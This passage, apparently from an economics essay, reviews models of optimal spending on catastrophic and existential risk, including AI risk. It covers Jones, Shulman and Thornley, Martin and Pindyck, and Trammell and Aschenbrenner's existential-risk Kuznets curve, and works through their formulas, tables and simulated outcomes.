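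Another difficulty is that the 0.3 percent counts the people who died despite everything the country did, whereas the return on the lost output was the deaths it prevented. Four percent of GDP is about $3,400 per person, so at $10 million per life the lost output paid for itself if it lowered the average American's risk of dying by 0.034 percentage points, or about 116,000 lives. Spending 4 percent a year on AI safety for ten years would cost ten times as much, so to pay for itself it would have to lower the risk by 0.34 points, a third of Jones's baseline. The pandemic offers no evidence on whether spending could achieve that. Lashkari makes the related point that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, whereas it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of.

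*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a comment on the paper in the same volume, adds that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Everyone on Earth shares the benefit of preventing extinction, so past spending to protect American lives may be a poor guide to what Americans would pay to prevent it. Chevalier proposes asteroid defence as a closer parallel. By her generous estimate, the United States has spent about $3 billion on it, and she guesses that this halved the risk. Over ten years, that works out at $0.75 million per American life saved, a tenth of the value in Jones's model.

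Chevalier's figure is probably too low. She counts an asteroid that could destroy a city as though it would kill every American if it landed anywhere in the country. Leaving out those smaller asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still a small fraction of $7.5 million. But a low budget doesn't prove that people put a low value on survival, because, as she points out, the public may find it hard to judge very small probabilities. In a 2023 survey she cites, 60 percent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA.

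### A cheaper programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also leave out benefits to future generations, but they ask a more modest question. They check whether the US government should pay for a particular list of measures under its ordinary rules for cost-benefit analysis.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which is a lower bar than extinction. They rely mainly on Toby Ord's estimates, which put the chance of catastrophe over the next century at 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is constant. Since at least 5 in 9 people would die, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance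 of dying in a car accident.

The measures include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect them to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans then follows in three steps:

0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million people ≈ 181,500 lives

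181,500 lives × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley chose inputs that make the cost-benefit test hard to pass. Their $7 million per life is the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation used for 2021, their 7 percent discount rate is the highest the government recommends, and they assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end. About $517 billion of the $646 billion in benefits goes to Americans already alive, and that alone is more than the cost. With the inputs they consider most reasonable (a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

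The case for the programme depends on the estimate that it would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and think it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This thought experiment explains what the estimate means but gives little reason to believe it. There is some margin for error, since the programme would break even with a reduction of 0.062 points, about a thirtieth of the total risk.

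This assumption largely explains the contrast with the corrected version of Jones's model. On Jones's baseline curve, the first $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same spending to lower the risk of a broader class of disasters by at least 20 times as much. Their estimate may be better for the first few hundred billion dollars, because they have specific projects in mind and the cheapest would be funded first. Neither paper has direct evidence of how much risk a dollar removes.

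Their case is also much less about AI than Jones's. Of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, about $300 billion would go to preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. They have a second argument for the pandemic measures that doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost.

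Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out for a political reason. A government that gave overwhelming weight to people not yet born would have to impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much and is far more likely to be adopted.

### Why the payments don't add up

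Jones notes that his framework could also cover asteroids or climate change. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows why it can be a mistake for a government to set a budget for each danger separately and then add up the budgets.

Their simplest example has two dates and two catastrophes, both of which destroy consumption without killing anyone. Consumption is 1 today. Unless society acts, both catastrophes will strike at the later date, and each will cut consumption in half, leaving a quarter. Society can avert either by giving up a fraction w of its consumption at both dates. With γ equal to 2 and no discounting, welfare is minus the sum of 1/c at the two dates:

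Avert neither: −(1 + 4) = −5

Avert one: −(1 + 2)/(1 − w)

Avert both: −(1 + 1)/(1 − w)

The most society would pay is the w that brings welfare back to −5. That is 40 percent of consumption to avert one catastrophe and 60 percent to avert both, which is less than the 80 percent total of two separate payments. Giving up 40 percent to avert the first leaves society poorer, so any further sacrifice reduces welfare more, and society would give up only a third of what remains to avert the second.

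Suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Each project alone passes a cost-benefit test, since its benefit of 40 percent exceeds its cost. But welfare is −4.62 if society averts one catastrophe and −4.73 if it averts both, so it should avert only one.

The example also shows that one danger can make it more worthwhile to avert another. Without the second catastrophe, society would pay only 33 percent to avert the first. With it, society may be poorer later, so the consumption that averting the first would save at that time is more valuable.

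Choosing the best project first and then working down the list can fail too. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes and γ again equal to 2. Society would pay 50 percent of consumption to avert the first and 37.5 percent to avert either of the others. Averting the first costs 33 percent, and averting each of the others costs 20 percent. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, but the best plan overall is to avert the other two and not the first. The ordinary rule works when γ is 1, and it is a good approximation when all the projects together, not just each one, are small compared with the economy. If society would pay 2 percent of consumption to avert each of many catastrophes, and averting each costs 1.5 percent, it should avert 17 and then stop.

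In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) combine disasters that destroy consumption with pandemics that kill part of the population, and again find that the most society would pay to avert both is less than the sum of the separate amounts. They measure the cost of deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they defend because even a severe pandemic means a small risk for each person. They also cite Hugonnier and colleagues, who estimate that people would pay only $447,000 to escape certain death, compared with a statistical value of $8.4 million from the same data, because nobody can pay more than they have. Multiplying a statistical value of $10 million by a large risk can therefore give a sum that people couldn't raise.

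For extinction risks, a small effect works in the other direction, because removing one danger makes people more likely to survive to benefit from removing another. With risks of about 1 percent, this raises the value of the second project by about 1 percent. The effect of giving up consumption can be far larger. A society with γ = 2 that already gives up 15.8 percent of its consumption for AI safety values each remaining dollar 41 percent more than before, so any further project has to save 41 percent more lives per dollar to be worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about 0.14 percent of GDP a year and would raise the number of lives a further project must save per dollar by only 0.3 percent.

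## Dividing researchers between growth and safety

Society can spend money only on safety measures that someone has already invented. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) asks how a society should divide its researchers between ideas that make people richer and ideas that keep them alive. He starts with a simpler case in which research can raise incomes or cause deaths but can't improve safety.

### Russian roulette

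In the working-paper version, Jones (2013) calls this a "Russian roulette" model of growth. Each generation inherits a level of consumption c and decides whether to do research. With probability 1 − π, research succeeds and raises consumption by a fraction ḡ. With probability π, it causes a disaster that kills that generation. A generation that does no research keeps c and takes no risk, so research is worthwhile if

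(1 − π) · u(c(1 + ḡ)) > u(c)

When ḡ is small, this is roughly v(c) < ḡ(1 − π)/π. The continuous-time version of this condition is Jones's 2024 rule for AI, which is to stop when v(c) reaches g/δ.

Whether growth lasts depends on how the value of life changes as people get richer. The next table shows the highest chance of disaster a generation would accept for a 50 percent rise in consumption, starting from v = 6 today.

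| Curvature γ | At today's consumption | At 10 times | At 100 times | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 4.7% | 3.7% | 0 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0 |

Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 percent per generation. With γ at 2, society does research for four generations and then stops for good, with a 96 percent chance of having avoided disaster. With γ at 1, it stops after 85 generations, with a 43 percent chance. With γ at 0.5, it never stops.

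In the 2013 version, a disaster kills one generation and the next one carries on. An earlier draft, by Jones (2010), also considers disasters that end humanity. In that case, a society with γ below 1 grows until the catastrophe happens, which it eventually does with probability one. A society with γ of 1 or more stops taking the risk and, if no catastrophe has happened by then, survives indefinitely.

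In the 2010 draft, each generation also chooses how fast to grow, and faster growth brings more risk. If γ is 2 and each 10 percent of growth adds 0.01 to cumulative risk, consumption rises by 27 percent in the first generation, 12 percent in the second and 5 percent in the third, and levels off at 1.57 times today's. The planner in Jones's 2024 article stops at the same consumption level when AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard. The chance of surviving the whole process is about 95 percent.

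### Inventing safety

Jones's richer model adds research that saves lives. People are either workers, who produce goods using existing ideas, or scientists, who find new ideas. Both groups divide between a consumption sector and a safety sector, which makes things like drugs, airbags and pollution scrubbers. If A and B are output per worker in the two sectors, total consumption C and total safety output H are

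C = A · L_C and H = B · L_H

and technology improves each year by

Ȧ = S_A^λ · A^φ and Ḃ = S_B^λ · B^φ

L stands for workers and S for scientists. The exponent λ is at most 1, so doubling the number of scientists at most doubles the rate of discovery. Because φ is below 1, each further 1 percent gain in technology takes more research than the last, so steady growth requires a growing number of scientists. If the split between sectors stays fixed, output per person eventually grows by k = λ/(1 − φ) percent for every 1 percent of population growth. Jones considers values of k from 0.5 to 2 plausible.

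In this model, δ is an individual's risk of dying, not the risk of extinction, and consumption does nothing to raise it. If each person buys h units of safety goods, δ equals h^(−β), so 1 percent more safety goods lowers mortality by β percent. The best division of workers satisfies

L_H/L_C = β · δ · V

where V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. This has the same form as the rule for safety budgets in Jones's 2025 paper, effectiveness times risk times the value of life.

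As society gets richer, δ falls and V rises, so the split depends on which changes faster. Safety growth lowers δ at a rate proportional to β, and consumption growth raises V at a rate proportional to γ − 1. If γ is greater than 1 + β, the value of life wins, and the shares of workers and scientists in the safety sector both approach 100 percent. Consumption per person keeps growing, but only at a fraction of the feasible rate:

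[1 + β(1 + k)] / [1 + (γ − 1)(1 + k)]

With β at 0.25 and k at 1, this fraction is 75 percent when γ is 1.5 and 50 percent when γ is 2. If γ is less than 1 + β, mortality falls so quickly that further safety work becomes less worthwhile. Labour then moves back toward producing consumption goods, and consumption grows at the full rate. Total GDP eventually grows at the full rate in both cases, because it includes safety goods.

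With γ at 2, growth therefore stops in the roulette model but only slows in the richer one. In the roulette model, risk comes from growth itself, so the only way to remove it is to stop growing. In the richer model, mortality depends on how many safety goods people have, and a society can keep adding safety goods while its consumption rises.

In a simulation loosely matched to the United States, with γ at 2.7 and β at 0.6, the planner puts 21 percent of scientists and 36 percent of GDP into the safety sector today. Consumption growth eventually falls from 1.6 to 1.3 percent a year, although 3.2 percent would be feasible.

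Jones compares the model with health data, which he treats as suggestive rather than as a test. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007. Over that period, mortality fell by 1.2 percent a year while real health spending rose by 4.1 percent a year. If spending caused the whole decline, β would be 0.29, and safety would win if γ is above about 1.3. The evidence on γ is mixed. Two studies he cites find that the value of life rises about twice as fast as income, which fits a γ of 2, but a review of many studies finds that it rises more slowly than income. Because β here measures protection against ordinary causes of death, these data don't show how well money or research can prevent extinction.

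### When consumption is dangerous

Aschenbrenner adapted the model to existential risk in 2019. He kept Jones's two sectors, but made consumption a source of danger and used total output instead of output per person. The chance of a nuclear winter, for example, depends on how many weapons exist and not on the number per head. His hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β)

where δ̄ is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and β measures how strongly safety output lowers it. The gap ε − β is the scale effect, which determines what happens to risk when both sectors grow by the same proportion. With ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, doubling both sectors raises the hazard rate by 7 percent. If ε were 0.2, doubling both would lower it by 7 percent.

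The planner's rule for dividing workers now has an extra term:

L_H/L_C = β · δ · V / (1 − ε · δ · V)

The denominator is the benefit of more consumption minus the risk it adds. Suppose a year of life is worth 4 years of consumption, the discount rate is 2 percent and the hazard rate is 0.1 percent. A whole life is then worth about 190 years of consumption, and δV is 0.19. With ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, about 6 percent of workers should be in the safety sector.

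There is a limit to what moving people into safety can achieve. Suppose nearly everyone works on safety and consumption per person stays constant. Total consumption then grows with the population, at a rate n, and safety output grows at (1 + k)n. The hazard rate falls only if

ε < β(1 + k)

The table shows the long-run change in the hazard rate for three values of ε when β is 0.3, k is 1, γ is 1.5 and the population grows by 1 percent a year.

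| ε | Fixed split between sectors | Planner's split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | falls 0.2% a year | falls 0.29% a year |
| 0.4 | rises 0.2% a year | falls 0.11% a year |
| 0.7 | rises 0.8% a year | rises 0.1% a year even with nearly everyone in safety |

When ε is 0.2, growth makes the world safer without any change in priorities. When ε is 0.4, survival depends on moving people into safety, and γ determines whether the planner moves them fast enough. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially, so cumulative risk is finite. This holds at any positive discount rate, even though the planner gives no extra weight to a larger future population. If γ is at or below 1, the planner still moves people into safety, but cumulative risk grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. When ε is 0.7, no division of labour can contain the risk.

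Aschenbrenner's equations don't generally support his claim that, in this last case, halting population growth would bring only temporary relief because safety technology would stop improving. A constant number of scientists would still make discoveries, though at a falling percentage rate. If consumption also stayed constant, the hazard rate would eventually fall like t to the power −β/(1 − φ), and cumulative risk would be finite if β/(1 − φ) exceeded 1. With β at 0.3, that requires φ above 0.7. The case is therefore hopeless if the population keeps growing, but not necessarily if it levels off.

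### Which world this is

Aschenbrenner thinks that ε is probably greater than β. Output, existential risk and the share of output spent on safety all seem to have risen over the past century. If risk rises while safety at least keeps pace with consumption, ε must be greater than β. But he found no good data on safety spending, and he considers the hopeless case "surprisingly possible".

His hazard function fits this history badly. He suggests that efforts to reduce existential risk were close to zero a century or two ago, but in the formula, almost no safety output means a very high hazard. If consumption 200 years ago was a hundredth of today's level and safety output was a thousandth, then with ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, the hazard rate would have been 26 percent higher than it is now. With β still at 0.3, ε must be above 0.45 for risk to have risen at all since then, and 0.95 for it to have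 risen tenfold. A value of 0.95 is in the hopeless region even if k is 2, the top of Jones's range. But a formula that makes risk infinite when safety spending is zero is unreliable for periods when spending was tiny, so this result doesn't show that humanity is doomed. For the same reason, history is a poor guide to the scale effect.

### The simulated path

Aschenbrenner simulated the middle case with γ at 1.5, ε at 0.4, β at 0.3, a discount rate of 2 percent and population growth of 1 percent. He chose the other inputs so that, in the year representing today, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent and about 95 percent of workers are in the consumption sector. The equations allow growth to start high and then fall, or to start low and then rise. He used a path with rising growth because it looks more like recorded history.

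Nearly all scientists are also in the consumption sector today. As people get richer, workers move into safety first and scientists follow, until nearly everyone in both groups works on safety. The order is similar in Jones's simulation, where a smaller share of scientists than of workers is in the safety sector today. Early on, society gets safer mainly by making more of the safety goods it already knows how to make.

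The hazard rate keeps rising for centuries before it falls. The probability of surviving indefinitely from today is 19.3 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.65, equal to 1,650 years at today's rate. This figure depends heavily on the assumed hazard today. If the whole curve were a tenth as high, the chance of survival would be 85 percent. If the population grew at 2 percent instead of 1 percent for thirty years, the chance of survival would rise from 19.3 to 20.8 percent, because people would become rich enough to pay for safety sooner.

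The path assumes that society divides its labour in the best way for an impatient public, with about 5 percent of the world's workers employed in existential safety, broadly defined. By contrast, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that explicit spending on reducing existential risk was about $100 million a year in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite this estimate but think it is probably far too low, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and many measures that also prevent smaller disasters. Even so, if a real society spent less on safety than the planner, it would face a higher hazard than the simulation shows.

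### What the rebuilt model dropped

In Aschenbrenner's 2020 working paper, researchers choose between two types of technology. By 2024, he and Philip Trammell had replaced these with a single index of technology, which grows at a constant rate whatever the planner does. The planner chooses only how much potential consumption to give up for safety.

The new model is much easier to solve. It gives explicit formulas for the planner's policy and for the long-run decline in risk, whereas the old one needed a simulation to trace the path from today. Growth no longer depends on a growing population, and some of the results hold for a broad class of hazard functions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also believe the new model avoids a criticism the philosopher David Thorstad made of the earlier draft.

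However, the 2024 model can't show how many scientists should work on safety, or what happens if safety research is harder than other research. It also can't represent speeding up protective technologies while holding back dangerous ones. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, and Aschenbrenner had set out to formalise it. The 2024 paper assumes that a richer society can always lower the hazard without cutting consumption, whereas in the 2019 model this depended on the scale effect and the productivity of research. The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper gives invention a more direct role again, with faster technological solutions as one of two ways development can lower risk.

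## Why optimal safety spending can make risk rise and then fall

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, every new technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy responds, but under the planner's best policy the hazard rate can rise for a while and then fall towards zero. They call this path the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in 1955 that inequality first rises and later falls as a country develops. Environmental economists also use his name for a similar pattern in pollution.

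The curve can be used as an economic argument for the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will be much lower later if humanity survives. Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Toby Ord held some form of this view, but Thorstad objected in 2022 that its supporters had mostly asserted it without arguing for it.

The equations below come from the paper's December 2024 version, whose main claim is that speeding up technology usually lowers total risk. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead ask which growth rate minimises risk. Gan cites a slightly later version, dated 5 January 2026.

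### The hazard function

Let A be the most that society could consume with its current technology, and let x be the share that it actually consumes. Potential consumption grows at a constant rate g, and actual consumption is

C = A · x

Setting x below 1 can mean paying for something like pandemic detection, or banning a production process that is profitable but dangerous. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

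where δ̄ is a constant. A 1 percent advance in technology raises the hazard by α percent, and a 1 percent cut in the share consumed lowers it by β percent. In the paper's simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard and halving x divides it by four.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner put three restrictions on these numbers. One is that α must be above zero. They assume, as pessimists do, that technology has made the world more dangerous and would keep doing so if policy never changed.

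They also require β to be greater than α. Replacing x with C/A shows why:

δ = δ̄ · C^β / A^(β−α)

If people keep consuming the same amount while technology advances, the hazard falls only when β exceeds α. With the simulation's values, a society that doubles its potential and spends the whole gain on safety halves its hazard rate. If β were no larger than α, technological progress would never make today's standard of living safer, and people could escape the risk only by letting consumption fall to zero.

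The last restriction is that β exceeds 1, which gives safety spending diminishing returns. When β is 2, giving up the first tenth of potential consumption removes 19 percent of the original hazard, the second tenth removes 17 percent of it, and the final tenth removes 1 percent. This restriction is based partly on Shulman and Thornley's estimate of what a safety programme could achieve.

The model's optimistic conclusions depend mostly on the assumption that β exceeds α. The argument for this assumption is that catastrophe is otherwise unavoidable, so the speed of growth makes no difference to survival. That is a good reason to study this case, but it isn't evidence that β is larger.

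### When the sacrifice begins

Write V for the value of civilisation, meaning the expected discounted welfare of everyone from now on. The planner is considering whether to consume 1 percent more. The gain is proportional to C·u′(C). The cost is a hazard rate that is β percent higher, and so a greater chance of losing V. Consuming everything is the best policy as long as

C·u′(C) ≥ β · δ · V

Dividing V by C·u′(C) expresses the value of civilisation in years of current consumption. If L stands for that number of years, the planner starts to give up consumption when the hazard rate reaches

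δ = 1/(β · L)

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible, and today is year 75. The discount rate and the growth rate are both 2 percent, and γ is 1.5. With these values, civilisation is worth about 210 years of consumption today, so giving up consumption for safety becomes worthwhile only when the hazard rate reaches 0.24 percent a year. The actual hazard rate is 0.11 percent, so the planner spends nothing on safety.

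Growth closes this gap by raising the hazard and lowering the threshold. The hazard rises by 2 percent a year along with technology. The threshold falls because richer people have a more valuable future to lose and an extra unit of consumption matters less to them, which is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner call safety "a luxury." By year 100, civilisation is worth about 280 years of consumption, which lowers the threshold to 0.18 percent, and the hazard has risen to the same level.

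The threshold also depends on how well safety spending works. If β were 5 instead of 2, the threshold today would be below 0.1 percent, and the planner would already be spending.

### How fast the risk then falls

After the switching date the planner keeps the two sides equal. Since C·u′(C) is C^(1−γ), this means

C^(1−γ) = β · δ · V

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling and so does V. In the simulation V is already about 70 and can never exceed 100, which is the value of a perfectly safe future with unlimited consumption. Once V has nearly stopped rising, the hazard rate has to fall in step with C^(1−γ). If consumption grows at a rate g_C, the hazard therefore changes at

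g_δ = −(γ − 1) · g_C

The hazard function gives a second expression for the same rate:

g_δ = β · g_C − (β − α) · g

Setting the two equal gives the long-run growth rates:

g_C = (β − α) · g / (β + γ − 1)

g_δ = −(γ − 1)(β − α) · g / (β + γ − 1)

With the simulation's values, consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year. Potential consumption still grows by 2 percent a year, so the share consumed shrinks by 1.2 percent a year. The planner splits each year's technological gain between higher consumption and greater safety.

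The discount rate ρ appears in neither formula. A planner who cares little about the distant future eventually lowers the hazard rate as quickly as a patient one, though from a higher level. Halving the discount rate to 1 percent would leave the hazard rate about 43 percent lower in the long run.

### Why γ has to exceed 1

As in Aschenbrenner's 2019 model, society has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Otherwise, an existential catastrophe eventually occurs, even with the same planner and technology.

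The equation C^(1−γ) = βδV explains why. Suppose consumption quadruples. If γ is 1.5, a further 1 percent of consumption is then worth half as much as before, while V, already close to its ceiling, has hardly changed. The hazard rate δ must therefore halve to keep the two sides equal. If γ is 0.5, the further 1 percent is worth twice as much, but V eventually doubles too, because welfare has no upper limit and grows in proportion. The two increases cancel, so the planner keeps the hazard rate constant. Safety keeps getting cheaper in this case too, but the planner uses the savings for consumption instead of reducing the hazard further.

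When γ is exactly 1, a 1 percent increase in consumption always adds the same amount of utility. V then grows linearly over time, so the hazard rate falls like 1/t, which is just too slow to keep the long-run chance of survival above zero.

The table gives the long-run outcome for several values of γ, with everything else as in the simulation.

| Curvature γ | Growth of the share consumed | Growth of consumption | Hazard rate in the long run | Can society survive indefinitely? |
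|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0% a year | 1.0% a year | constant at 0.5% a year | no |
| 1 | −1.0% | 1.0% | falls like 1/t | no |
| 1.5 | −1.2% | 0.8% | falls 0.4% a year | yes |
| 2 | −1.3% | 0.7% | falls 0.7% a year | yes |
| 3 | −1.5% | 0.5% | falls 1.0% a year | yes |

If γ were 0.5, a society would last about 200 years on average once its hazard rate levelled off. If γ were 1, its chance of survival would eventually halve each time the elapsed time doubled.

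In Jones's Russian roulette model, a society with γ equal to 1 can also survive, because stopping research eliminates the risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the danger comes from existing technology and remains as long as people consume anything.

The threshold makes a sharp difference only over infinite time. With γ at 1.01, the hazard rate would eventually fall by about 1 percent a century. A society could then possibly survive indefinitely, but its prospects over the next few thousand years would be much like those of a society with γ at 1. The simulation uses a γ of 1.5, which is well above the threshold, but the hazard rate still declines slowly.

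### Four centuries in the simulation

The next table follows the simulated society, with figures calculated from the paper's equations. Potential and actual consumption are multiples of today's level.

| Year | Potential consumption | Share given up for safety | Actual consumption | Hazard rate per year | Chance of surviving from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (today) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.11% | 100% |
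| 100 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.18% | 97% |
| 200 | 12 | 71% | 3.5 | 0.11% | 84% |
| 300 | 90 | 92% | 7.6 | 0.07% | 77% |
| 400 | 665 | 97.5% | 17 | 0.045% | 73% |
| Without end | | | | | 65% |

In this simulation, the hazard peaks around year 100 and takes another century to return to its present level. In the long run, it halves about every 170 years. More than nine-tenths of the cumulative risk that the society still faces comes after the peak, and about a quarter comes after year 400. The time of perils therefore lasts for centuries, though the risk in any one of those years is modest.

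Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose δ̄, α and β so that the hazard today would be about 0.1 percent, the rate used in the Stern Review, and would start to fall near year 100, which makes the graph clear. The date of the peak is therefore not a forecast. The utility function again gives life no value at low consumption, here a ninth of today's level, which people on the simulated growth path passed only around 1914. In a proof that depends on the same feature, they concede that the argument "takes the model too literally".

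If technology were ten times as dangerous at every level, the planner would start spending on safety much earlier. Society would already be giving up about 39 percent of its potential consumption, which would hold today's hazard to 0.4 percent a year instead of 1.1 percent. The chance of surviving indefinitely would be a little under one half. This tenfold increase in danger raises the long-run hazard by only about 60 percent, because the planner offsets most of it.

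All of this depends on the planner's willingness to give up consumption for safety. If the society in the table never gave up any, its hazard rate would reach nearly 10 percent a year by year 300, and its chance of surviving that long would be under 1 percent. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the paper, concludes that growth "builds its own seatbelts". But by year 400, safety takes up 97.5 percent of everything society could consume, and stopping that spending for a single year would mean a 51 percent chance of catastrophe.

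Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that technological development lowers risk largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe". They do not claim that growth makes regulation unnecessary, and they add that nothing in the paper supports the view that x should never be far below 1.

### What the model owes to pollution economics

The hazard function closely follows one that Nancy Stokey used for environmental damage in *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998). The society in her model also chooses how much of its potential output to produce, and dirtier production yields more. People use the dirtiest methods available while they are poor, so pollution rises with growth. Once they are rich enough, they begin to clean up and pollution falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit Stokey and note that she studied how damage shapes policy over time, whereas they study the probability of an event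 that can happen only once.

Existential risk poses a harder question than pollution does, because a society can live indefinitely with pollution that has peaked and settled at a tolerable level, but not with a hazard rate that has settled above zero.

The model also inherits a weakness from Stokey's. The hazard rises only while society spends nothing on safety, and it starts to fall as soon as spending begins. This happens because the model assumes that the first dollar of safety spending has only a limited effect. As long as that effect is worth less than a dollar of consumption, the planner spends nothing. Over the past century, however, existential risk and safety spending both seem to have risen.

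Trammell and Aschenbrenner get rid of the sudden switch by multiplying the hazard function by an extra term:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β · [1 − (1 − x)^0.6]/x

In this version, the first safety measures are extremely effective. Giving up 0.1 percent of consumption lowers the hazard by 1.7 percent, compared with 0.2 percent in the original version, and giving up 1 percent lowers it by 7 percent instead of 2. Some spending is worthwhile as soon as civilisation is worth preserving. At first, this spending lowers the hazard by less than technology raises it, so spending and risk rise together, and the hazard falls only later. With the rest of the simulation nearly unchanged, the planner would give up a little over 1 percent of potential consumption today.

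The extra term approaches a constant as x gets small, so the long-run growth rates stay the same. Its shape must be chosen carefully, because if early safety measures were even more effective, the planner would spend heavily from the outset, and in other versions the hazard would fall even in the early years. The modified model therefore shows that a century of rising risk and rising budgets is compatible with a Kuznets curve, but not that such a century is a sign that risk will soon fall.

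In another variant, safety comes from redundant safeguards. Each unit of consumption carries some risk, and each safeguard added per unit multiplies that risk by a fixed fraction. Suppose the fraction is one half. A society that devotes half its potential output to safeguards has one for each unit of consumption. It also consumes half as much, so its hazard is a quarter of what it would be with no safety effort. If it devotes nine-tenths to safeguards, it has nine per unit, and its hazard falls to about 1/5,000 of that level. In the constant-elasticity model with β at 2, devoting the same share to safety would lower the hazard only to 1/100.

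With safeguards this powerful, the share consumed shrinks only in inverse proportion to time. Consumption eventually grows at close to the full 2 percent a year, and the hazard falls by 1 percent a year instead of 0.4. This result assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If one mistake or adversary could defeat several at once, adding more would help much less.

### When consumption should stop growing

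In all the versions so far, consumption keeps growing even as people spend a growing share of their potential consumption on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also ask when a planner would want consumption to stop growing while technology continues to advance.

Their test holds consumption at some level C and lets technology improve without limit. It then compares the two things that society could do with one more unit of output. Let ∂δ/∂C be the amount that an extra unit of consumption still adds to the hazard rate once technology is very advanced, and let V̄ be the highest value that civilisation can reach. The test is the ratio

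R(C) = (∂δ/∂C) · V̄ / u′(C)

If R is above 1 at high levels of consumption, another unit of consumption does more harm by raising risk than it does good, so consumption can't grow without limit. Otherwise, growth continues forever. In the constant-elasticity model, R goes to zero because β exceeds α and better technology makes any given level of consumption safer and safer.

Suppose the simulation also includes a hazard that depends only on consumption, not on technology. This hazard is 0.01 percent a year today, about a tenth of the existing hazard, and rises in proportion to consumption. The planner lets consumption rise to about 11.5 times today's level, then holds it there and puts every later advance in technology into safety. The existing hazard eventually fades away as before, but the added hazard stays at 0.115 percent a year permanently, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

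Ending consumption growth therefore doesn't make this society safe. Under most of the hazard functions that Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider, when the planner's best policy is to stop consumption from growing, the hazard rate doesn't go to zero and survival is impossible. The exception is a hazard function in which each further percentage cut in consumption removes an ever larger percentage of the risk, without limit. In most cases, growth ends because there are risks that technology can't remove.

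A lower discount rate can't tip a planner from endless growth into stagnation if, as they assume, safety spending doesn't have increasing returns. They suggest it could, since a lower rate raises V̄ and with it the ratio R. Under their assumption, though, each further unit of consumption adds at least as much risk as the one before, while its value to people who are already rich keeps shrinking towards zero. R therefore eventually passes 1 at every discount rate if advanced technology leaves any of this added risk, and is zero at every discount rate if it leaves none.

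Patience affects only the level at which consumption stops growing. In the example, halving the discount rate to 1 percent lowers the ceiling from 11.5 to about 7.5 times today's consumption, and the permanent hazard from 0.115 to 0.075 percent a year. The more patient society would last longer on average but would still eventually suffer a catastrophe.

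## Diminishing returns and risk that spending cannot remove

In the simulation just described, society eventually gives up almost all of its potential consumption to pay for safety, so its survival depends on how far very large safety budgets can reduce risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that such budgets can push the hazard rate as close to zero as necessary. Jones's 2025 model of a single period of danger instead includes a risk floor, which is risk that no amount of spending can remove. A floor only moderately changes the budget for a single danger, but a permanent floor makes long-run survival impossible.

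### A floor under a one-time risk

Suppose the risk is D₀ if nobody spends anything on safety, and money can remove at most a share φ of it. (This φ has nothing to do with the exponent in Jones's research model.) People give up a share s of their income in each of the T years before the danger arrives. The risk that remains is

D(s) = (1 − φ) · D₀ + φ · D₀ · e^(−aTs)

The first term is the floor. The second shrinks by the same proportion with every further dollar, so each dollar removes less risk than the one before. The number a measures how effective the spending is. Jones guesses that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a fraction ξ = 1/2 of the removable risk, which gives a = −ln(1 − ξ) ≈ 0.69.

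At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much welfare as it saves. Let V be the value of a person's remaining life, here about 120 years of consumption. If the planner counts the cost in every year, the condition is

e^(aTs) = a · φ · D₀ · V · (1 − s)^γ

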